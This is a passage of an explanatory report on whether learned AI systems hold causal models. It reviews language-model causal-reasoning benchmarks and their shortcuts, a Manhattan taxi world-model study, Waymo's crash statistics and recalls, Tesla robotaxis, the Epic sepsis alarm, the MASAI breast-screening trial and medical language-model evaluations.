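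Supporters of scale can use the same theorem to argue that developers don't need to build in causal reasoning. If a system is trained on enough different environments, it can do well in all of them only by learning what causes what. And if a system is robust, the theorem guarantees that it has a causal model, even if critics call what it does pattern recognition.

Both arguments are valid because the theorem is conditional. It cannot be used to determine how robust an existing system is, which takes measurements like those in the section on unfamiliar conditions. The theorem also matters less when engineers restrict a system to a narrow operating domain. A system with no causal model will fail after some change, but the domain may exclude that change. For example, a drone that only photographs pipes for an inspector does not need a model of what closing a valve would do.

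### Language models and causal questions

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier methods, which worked from measurements. It also correctly answered 92% of a set of questions about what would have happened in a different situation.

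The same year, Matej Zečević and colleagues gave a less favourable explanation in a paper that called such models "causal parrots". Text contains many causal facts, such as that air gets colder with altitude, and a model can repeat them without being able to work out new ones. Either explanation would account for GPT-4's success with familiar pairs.

Also in 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tried to test reasoning separately from knowledge with Corr2Cause, whose questions use letters in place of familiar things. For example, a model might be told that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, then have to judge whether a causal claim must follow. Seventeen language models scored close to chance. Further training on such questions raised their scores, but the gains largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

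CLadder, a second test from 2023 by Jin and a partly different team, covers all three of Pearl's levels. Each item contains a short story, a statement of what causes what, some probabilities and a yes-or-no question. Guessing would give 50% correct answers, and GPT-4 got about 70% when prompted to follow the steps of a causal analysis. Jin's team concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality".

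Scores on CLadder can be too low. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) showed that comparing a model's formula with the expected one word for word rejects some correct answers written in another form. But the test leaves out a hard part of real decisions. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, CLadder supplies the causal structure and all the data, so a model never has to judge whether the evidence supports a causal conclusion, which the doctors in the pneumonia project had to do.

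### Reasoning models in 2026

Models that reason step by step now regularly score over 90% on CLadder. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these scores probably do not show causal reasoning.

A program generates CLadder's questions from templates, and the templates contain shortcuts. Many questions about the effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, reached 87% accuracy using only surface features of the text. CLadder has been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned these patterns from copies in their training data.

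Deleting the background conditions and the statement of what causes what from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting one or all of the probabilities made the answer impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. A sensible person who reads that 70% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it will guess that the drug helps, even if nobody has described the causes. Guessing can also beat chance when one number is missing. If two probabilities can each be anything from 0 to 1, someone who sees only one of them can say which is larger with 75% accuracy, by guessing that a high number is the larger one. Such guessing less easily explains why the models did better than chance when they were given no probabilities.

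Another experiment casts more doubt on whether GPT-5.2 reasons causally. It deleted one word or symbol at a time from questions given to the model. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in a question that the model had always answered correctly made it almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with different variables, its accuracy was 8% even before anything was deleted. Neither the deletion nor the change of variables would mislead someone working from the stated causes and probabilities.

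Clarke and colleagues also tested several leading models on CounterBench, a newer set of questions about what would have happened otherwise. All scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. A random forest does not model causes, so CounterBench must have shortcuts too, and a high score would have been weak evidence of causal reasoning. Scores near 50% are a clearer sign of failure, but they are surprising for models that can solve research problems in physics, and the way the test was set or marked may have contributed.

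Some results for reasoning models are positive. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jacqueline Maasch and colleagues in which o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was the only model whose performance did not decline as causal questions became more complex. Overall, the tests show that models know many causal facts, but the tests are poor evidence on whether models can work out new ones, because so many of the questions can be answered in other ways.

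### A street map inside a network

Researchers can also test whether a network has a consistent picture of its surroundings. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The training data contained turn-by-turn directions but no map, and nearly 100% of the turns the networks predicted were legal.

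Vafa and colleagues explain why making legal moves is weak evidence that a program has a model of the game. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 discs high, in which players keep going until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but it will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore devised stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection, a network with a consistent map should accept the same onward routes from both. If two routes lead to different intersections, it should accept some onward routes from one that it rejects from the other. The taxi networks did badly on these tests. When the researchers drew the map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The networks often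 found the shortest route, but their performance broke down when the researchers forced detours.

For two years this was a leading example of a system that predicts well without understanding its world. Then Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside one of the networks, which had learned from random routes. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity, and they also found information in the network about which moves were legal there and where most streets led. To check that the network used this information, they changed its internal record of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then made the correct final turn in at least one case.

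The failures occurred because the network lost track of the taxi's position on the map. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so a weak signal for one can be masked by others. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This was true of only 0.1% of situations in ordinary rides, but 5.4% in a test that reproduced Vafa's. The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides in that test and on 25.6% of rides with forced detours. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the competing ones, the network usually lost most of its tendency to make illegal moves.

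The network's behaviour was as unreliable as Vafa and colleagues had reported, but the cause was not a bad map. The network encodes where a turn leads, so it is a counterexample to the committee's general statement that learned systems have no model from which to predict the effects of actions. The counterexample is modest because it involves a single network in a small world where streets never close.

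The taxi network had a good map but still failed in unfamiliar conditions, which suggests that having a causal model may not cure brittleness. Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions, but a system still has to work them out.

### What counts as having a causal model?

Some of the disagreement is about what "causal model" means. Clarke and colleagues look for answers that depend on the right information, Beckmann and colleagues look for structure inside the network, and the Richens theorems start from successful action. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. The taxi network has the internal structure but does not always act successfully, while GPT-4 in 2023 gave correct answers about familiar causes and did poorly on unfamiliar ones.

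Correct answers are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread, because a system may have memorised them or found a shortcut. Asking about experiments that nobody has run would rule out memorisation. Internal structure is better evidence of how a system will behave in untested situations, but finding it takes access to the network and careful controls. It would also be harder to find in a general-purpose model than it was in a network trained only on Manhattan data.

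Successful action is the standard most relevant to safety. Operators deciding whether to close a valve need to know what will happen if they do, and it makes little difference whether the software represents this as a graph, a table or something no one can read. But success is evidence of a causal model only if testers have changed the factors that might affect the outcome. Correct predictions under the old admission policy, however many, would not have shown that the asthma model was safe to act on.

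A hospital could apply this standard before relying on a model. It would use the model to forecast deaths under several admission policies, including some it had never used, and then compare the forecasts with the results of trials that the model had not seen. If the model wrongly predicted that intensive care made no difference, the trials would reveal the error. But such trials are often unethical. As Caruana and colleagues note, doctors usually cannot withhold or randomise care just to collect better data, so hospitals often cannot carry out the interventions that would best test a medical model.

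## What the record of driverless cars shows

Companies have already put learned systems in charge of cars on public roads and counted the injuries. Waymo has the largest record, with 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) by the end of June 2026. Its safety website compares its crashes, regardless of who caused them, with an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

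| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row comes from about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If chance were the only source of error, the true reduction would very probably be more than 80%. The fairness of the benchmark therefore matters more to the comparison than chance does.

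### Building the human benchmark

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that all operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make human drivers look much safer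 than they are.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons may slightly favour human drivers.

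The last step adjusts for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, its benchmark should be 5, the rate human drivers would average with the same mix. A fleet with a rate of 3 would then be 40% below the benchmark, although it would look no better than human drivers if the benchmark were not adjusted.

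These choices matter because the benchmark varies far more between cities than Waymo's injury crash rate does. Waymo's rate runs from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Even in Los Angeles, the benchmark would have to be nearly three times too high for there to be no reduction.

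### Objections to the comparison

One objection to Waymo's safety figures is that the company produces them itself. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, using the first 56.7 million rider-only miles. They found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than among human drivers, with a wide margin of error because such crashes are rare, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers. The journal's reviewers were independent, and Waymo publishes the data behind the figures on its website, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. They cannot easily check whether a company has reported every crash, although NHTSA can investigate if it suspects gaps.

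David Zipper, a transport writer and a fellow at MIT, argued in Bloomberg in 2025 that it was still unknown whether robotaxis were safer than human drivers, partly because they had not driven far enough for a comparison of deaths. They still have not. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, about as far as a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. But they have been in fatal crashes, though not necessarily at fault. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger than on deaths.

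Critics also object to using the average human driver as the standard, because the average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted people, and many old cars. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so no one can calculate their crash rate in the same way. A rough test is still possible. If careful drivers had only a third of the average rate of serious crashes, the benchmark would fall from 0.21 to 0.07 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be more than 80% lower. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of people driving recent models and found that Waymo had about 90% fewer.

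A robotaxi also has no driver to injure and often travels empty, which lowers its injury count however well it drives. Airbag deployments are a better measure because they depend less on how many people are on board. The reduction in deployments is also 82%, so empty seats cannot explain most of the difference.

Objections about what the comparison omits are harder to answer. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas in the data gets much snow, and the benchmark excludes freeways. The figures are therefore good evidence about city streets in mild weather, a narrower operating domain than Cummings had in mind when she placed driverless cars at readiness level 6.

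### Hit from behind

Front-to-rear crashes had the smallest statistically clear reduction of any type of injury crash. Waymo had 88 of them, 48% fewer than the benchmark's 169. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 for the benchmark. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the benchmark's.

In an earlier study of crashes reported in California, Cummings found that driverless cars had rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of cars with human drivers. She suspected that the cars were braking hard for obstacles that were not there and that the drivers behind could not stop in time. This error, called phantom braking, is a perceptual limitation.

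The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Cummings's data were older, covered more than one company and included minor bumps. Driverless-car companies must report any contact that causes damage, while NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 60% or more of human drivers' damage-only crashes. In 41% of the Waymo collisions with vehicles or fixed objects in NHTSA's data, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour, and few human drivers would report a collision that slight.

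Waymo's rate of front-to-rear crashes that injure someone is about half the human rate, which counts against Cummings's figure as a description of Waymo in 2026. Her explanation, phantom braking, could still be partly right. But even without phantom braking, one would expect a smaller improvement in rear-end crashes than in intersection crashes, because a car can avoid most intersection crashes by being cautious but has less control over a driver who follows too closely. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often Waymo's cars brake hard for no good reason.

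### School buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation that October in response to media reports, according to its notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo explained the fault in the recall form it submitted in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had detected the buses and had stopped or were stopping. But Waymo had also designed the software to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the car was holding up the bus and should move on.

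Of the three limits, this failure is closest to a missing causal model. The bus was waiting for children, and the Waymo's software treated the car as a possible cause of the delay. Waymo did not disclose whether a learned component or a hand-written rule made the mistake, so the cause might equally be an ordinary programming error in which two sensible features conflicted. Either way, the fault appeared with an update, and the cars had previously had the same feature without this problem.

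Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. By January, the Austin school district had counted 23 illegal passes, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school, which would have narrowed the operating domain.

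One of the later incidents had a different cause, a failure of the human fallback. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on a clear morning in January, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The software was right to stop and check, but the worker, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the stopped bus.

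In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents the regulator had counted happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The repair may still have helped, because the fault was present for about two months before it, while the period after it covered most of a school year. If there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next eight, for example, most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than half. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

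The incidents show that the repair eliminated one way the failure could happen but not others. Cummings would expect this, because she thinks engineers who fix failures one at a time never finish. If Waymo's claim holds up, though, its engineers finished in a few months.

Another investigation followed a crash in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica (NHTSA, 2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. No sensor on the car could have seen the child through the SUV, so the main question is whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked cars around.

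### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

The car's perception worked in this case, but the car then did something that a good model of what deep water does to a moving car would have ruled out. The recall covers only faster roads, where stopping in a lane is itself dangerous, so the software may simply have given too much weight to the danger of stopping.

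Waymo restricted its cars the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall for 3,791 cars in May. Containing the problem by restricting the cars' operating domain took effect much faster than retraining could have.

Two months before the flood, Waymo presented a simulator that could generate a flooded street. Waymo has not disclosed whether it trained its cars on such scenes, so this one failure is weak evidence against simulated training. It does show that a company can simulate a danger before its cars on the road can handle it.

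### Closed freeway lanes

The failures on freeways also came back after a repair. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on the same day, in which its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where work was under way.

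The Phoenix events reflect a perceptual limitation if the software misread the signs, or brittleness if it had never properly learned what a closed ramp looks like. Waymo said that in the May events the cars failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards, but it did not distinguish between these causes.

That second cause resembles the faults with buses and floods. In each case the car may have detected what mattered and then prioritized a different goal, so better sensors would not help much. None of the four limits describes this exactly, and it fits better at the top of Cummings's ladder, where rules conflict and someone has to judge which matters more.

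Waymo took its cars off the freeways after the May events, updated the software in June and began returning them on 25 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. In the same week, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them.

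California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, until the company shows it has corrected the problem of its cars repeatedly entering zones where people were working. A department spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" for this reason (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts this as the company's second halt on California freeways in 2026.

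On 19 November Waymo filed a recall over the closed lanes, before it had finished a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Press accounts differ on how many cars the recall covers. Rivers gives 4,488, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. The lower figure matches the total in the earlier construction-zone recall, so someone may have copied it from there.

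### A power cut and a hidden police officer

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe, and so many requests came in at once that the replies were late.

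This can happen quickly. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of remote help every 200 minutes, which keeps five workers busy on average. If a power cut means each car needs that help every five minutes, the company needs 200 workers. The cars coped with most junctions in the actual event, which is therefore weak evidence that the driving software was brittle. But the service as a whole was brittle in Woods's sense, because it worked normally up to a certain load and then collapsed.

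Waymo filed a second recall on the same day as the one for closed lanes. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car followed the officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of them. A person would assume that the order still stood, using expectation to fill in missing information, which Cummings calls top-down reasoning. The collision is the clearest example of her argument in the filings. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, so it evidently considers the problem fixable.

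### One fault in thousands of cars

In all three recall forms described above, Waymo put the share of recalled cars with the defect at 100%. Every copy of a program has the same fault, whereas a cracked part may be present in only a few of every hundred cars recalled for it.

Copies of the software also tend to fail together. In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software mispredicted the pickup's path. Suppose 100 human drivers pass a lane closure and each has a 1% chance of driving into it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that seven or more drive into it is about 1 in 14,000. If 100 cars run the same program, one car's mistake makes it likely that the next car will make the same mistake, because the closure has not changed.

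People's errors are not fully independent either, as the five drivers who passed the school bus in Austin show. A confusing road layout misleads many people. But drivers differ in experience and attention, so some will notice what others miss.

Rare faults also appear sooner in a large fleet. In 2025 NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in five million miles would appear about every two and a half weeks, whereas one person driving 13,000 miles a year would take almost 400 years to encounter it. This helps engineers find the fault, and they can then apply one repair to every car. Eight weeks passed between the first known school-bus failure and the end of the update. The danger is a fault that causes a disaster the first time it occurs, or one that affects hundreds of cars before anyone can respond.

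### How a low crash rate and odd failures fit together

A driverless car's average crash rate can be very good even when its failures are concentrated in a small share of the driving. The numbers in this example are invented, though the totals are close to Waymo's. Suppose 0.1% of miles involve something unusual, such as a closed lane or a flood, and injury crashes per million miles are as follows:

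| | Ordinary miles | Odd miles | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 0.6 | 50 | 0.65 |
| Human drivers | 3.7 | 10 | 3.71 |

The robotaxis are five times as dangerous as human drivers in odd situations but still have less than a fifth as many crashes overall. They would lose that advantage only if odd situations made up more than about 7% of miles. The overall rate in the last column is the relevant one for a passenger choosing how to get home, but for a construction worker on a freeway it is the rate in odd situations, shown in the middle column.

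The filings give no success rate for driverless cars in unfamiliar situations, because regulators and journalists record the closed lane that a Waymo entered, not the hundreds it may have avoided. They therefore don't show whether the National Academies committee's claim about "most novel situations" is true. If a dark traffic signal counts as a novel situation, they do refute the broader claim that AI can't perform adequately in any novel situation.

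The absence of injuries in the eleven freeway incidents is also weak evidence of safety, because it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of injury as high as 24% in each. California's regulator did not need a death to conclude that the risk was too high.

Hidden bias is the only limit that does not appear in these filings, possibly because the data cannot reveal it. Waymo breaks its crashes down by city and by type, with separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but not by the age or skin colour of the people its cars hit. With only seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, even a large difference between groups would not show up. Researchers would have to look for it in tests of how well the systems detect different groups of people.

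The record is strong evidence against the claim that brittleness would keep driverless cars from being safer than people on ordinary streets. It is also evidence against the expectation that the odd failures would fade as the cars drove more miles, since four of Waymo's recalls date from 2026, when it had more data than ever. Recalls are an imperfect count, because the company usually decides when to file one and its cars only recently began carrying the public on freeways. But a new kind of road brought new kinds of failure, as would be expected if the limits come from learned patterns. So far, the record best supports the engineering view. Most of these failures hurt nobody, partly because the cars could still detect and avoid people and obstacles while doing the wrong thing, and partly because Waymo could withdraw them from floods and freeways within days.

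### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's record does not support a comparable conclusion. Its robotaxis use cameras without lidar, so a good record would be evidence that cheaper sensors are enough for safe driving. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car, and Tesla began removing these employees from some cars in January 2026. Miles driven with an employee on board are not equivalent to Waymo's, because the employee may have prevented crashes.

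The early distances were also too short to compare crash rates reliably. By October 2025 Tesla had reported about 250,000 miles in Austin. At Waymo's benchmark rate for that city, human drivers would have had about 0.8 injury crashes over that distance, so either zero or two crashes would have been weak evidence of a difference. Tesla would need about 18 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate of such crashes is below the human rate in Austin.

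Tesla has also been less open than Waymo. In its crash reports to NHTSA from 2025, it had the descriptions of what happened withheld as confidential business information, while Waymo's were public. Outsiders could count Tesla's crashes but could not tell, for example, whether someone else had hit the car at a red light or the car had failed to detect an obstacle.

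## What the record in hospitals, aviation and military operations shows

Waymo can compare its number of crashes with the hundreds of millions of miles its cars have driven. Hospitals, airlines and armed forces publish no similar data on their AI systems, so the evidence in these fields comes from a few careful studies, regulators' decisions and journalists' reporting. The evidence is strongest in hospitals, where researchers can compare a system's predictions with what happened to the patients.

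### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that used those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model covering 38,455 hospital stays. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is a score of how well a model ranks patients by risk, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alarms on 18% of all stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

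The model's use of antibiotic orders may have been part of the problem. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the order predicts sepsis well in old records. But an alarm that depends on the order comes too late to give the doctor new information. The order is a shortcut, like the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had retrained it. They set each system's alarm threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

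| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the same test, and the new version did better at every site. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, so the improvement reflects more than better detection of what doctors already suspect.

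But performance varied between sites even after local retraining. The model did worst at the two specialist hospitals, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. The thresholds varied even more, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms than it expected.

The 60% figure also leaves out 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, because Epic advises against using the model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The model therefore caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there, although doctors may have recognised many of the excluded cases on arrival.

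False alarms outnumber correct ones largely because sepsis is rare. Among 1,000 Michigan patients in the test, about 41 had sepsis. The model caught 25 of them and wrongly flagged about 163 of the other 959. A model that was equally accurate everywhere would also have this problem.

An audit found no major differences in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with each group's rate of sepsis. The study did not test whether the alarms saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health organisations still used the old one.

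### A randomised trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial provides much better evidence of benefit. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

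Screening of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*Augmentation or erosion?*). In the full group, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*).

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found between screenings and often grow fast. The latest results, reported in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both methods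 correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

The trial randomly assigned participants to screening with or without AI support, so it measured the effect of introducing the AI. But it covered a narrow operating domain, with one AI product and one make of mammography machine in one country, and a radiologist read every image. It also did not record ethnicity, so it cannot rule out a hidden bias between ethnic groups.

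Newer software may not catch more of the cancers that radiologists miss. When researchers compared two versions of the AI on Norwegian mammograms, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older. Some interval cancers are invisible at screening, so no software could flag them all.

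### Language models as medical advisers

In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, published a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

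The evidence on patients' health was weaker. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The adviser also received only what the clinician had typed. If a clinician did not ask about a symptom, the adviser could point out the gap but could not examine the patient. The study therefore supports using AI as a second check on ordinary cases, but not letting it treat patients alone.

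Microsoft has tested a system that works through a case by itself. A program called an orchestrator makes a language model act as a panel of doctors, deciding what to ask, ordering tests and revising the diagnosis as results arrive (KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026)). Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

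The physicians did worse on the very hard cases than on the typical ones, but the system did not. That counts against the simple claim that AI fails whenever a case is unusual. But a disease that a family doctor has never seen may be well described in the medical literature, and a language model may have been trained on much of it. A better test of how AI handles new cases would be an illness that nobody had yet described, as COVID-19 was in December 2019.

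The comparison also favoured the system in some ways. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would send such cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients. The journal's cases are also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Microsoft partly addressed this in an earlier version of the study by setting aside the most recent cases.

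Supporters of scale can also note that, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the system's results depend heavily on the language model it runs on, so a better model should improve them without a new design. Microsoft plans to try the system on real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. In April, researchers from that hospital and Harvard Medical School reported that another AI model diagnosed patients better than doctors did (Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026)).

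### Right answers without the evidence

High scores on medical questions do not always come from the medical evidence. In 2025 Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave leading models diagnostic questions with images, then removed the images. GPT-5's accuracy on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell only from about 81% to 68%.

That result has an innocent explanation, because a patient's history can be enough for a diagnosis. The team therefore picked out 175 questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20%, but GPT-5 got about 38% right. If it knew the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest, then

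k + 0.2 × (1 − k) = 0.38, so k ≈ 0.23.

Without the evidence, the model scored as well as someone who knew almost a quarter of the answers. It may have memorized published questions or used clues in the wording of the options. Neither would help a doctor with a new patient, because the case would be new and there would be no list of five diagnoses to choose from.

In another test, the team replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, which suggests it had often relied on an association between the question and the original answer.

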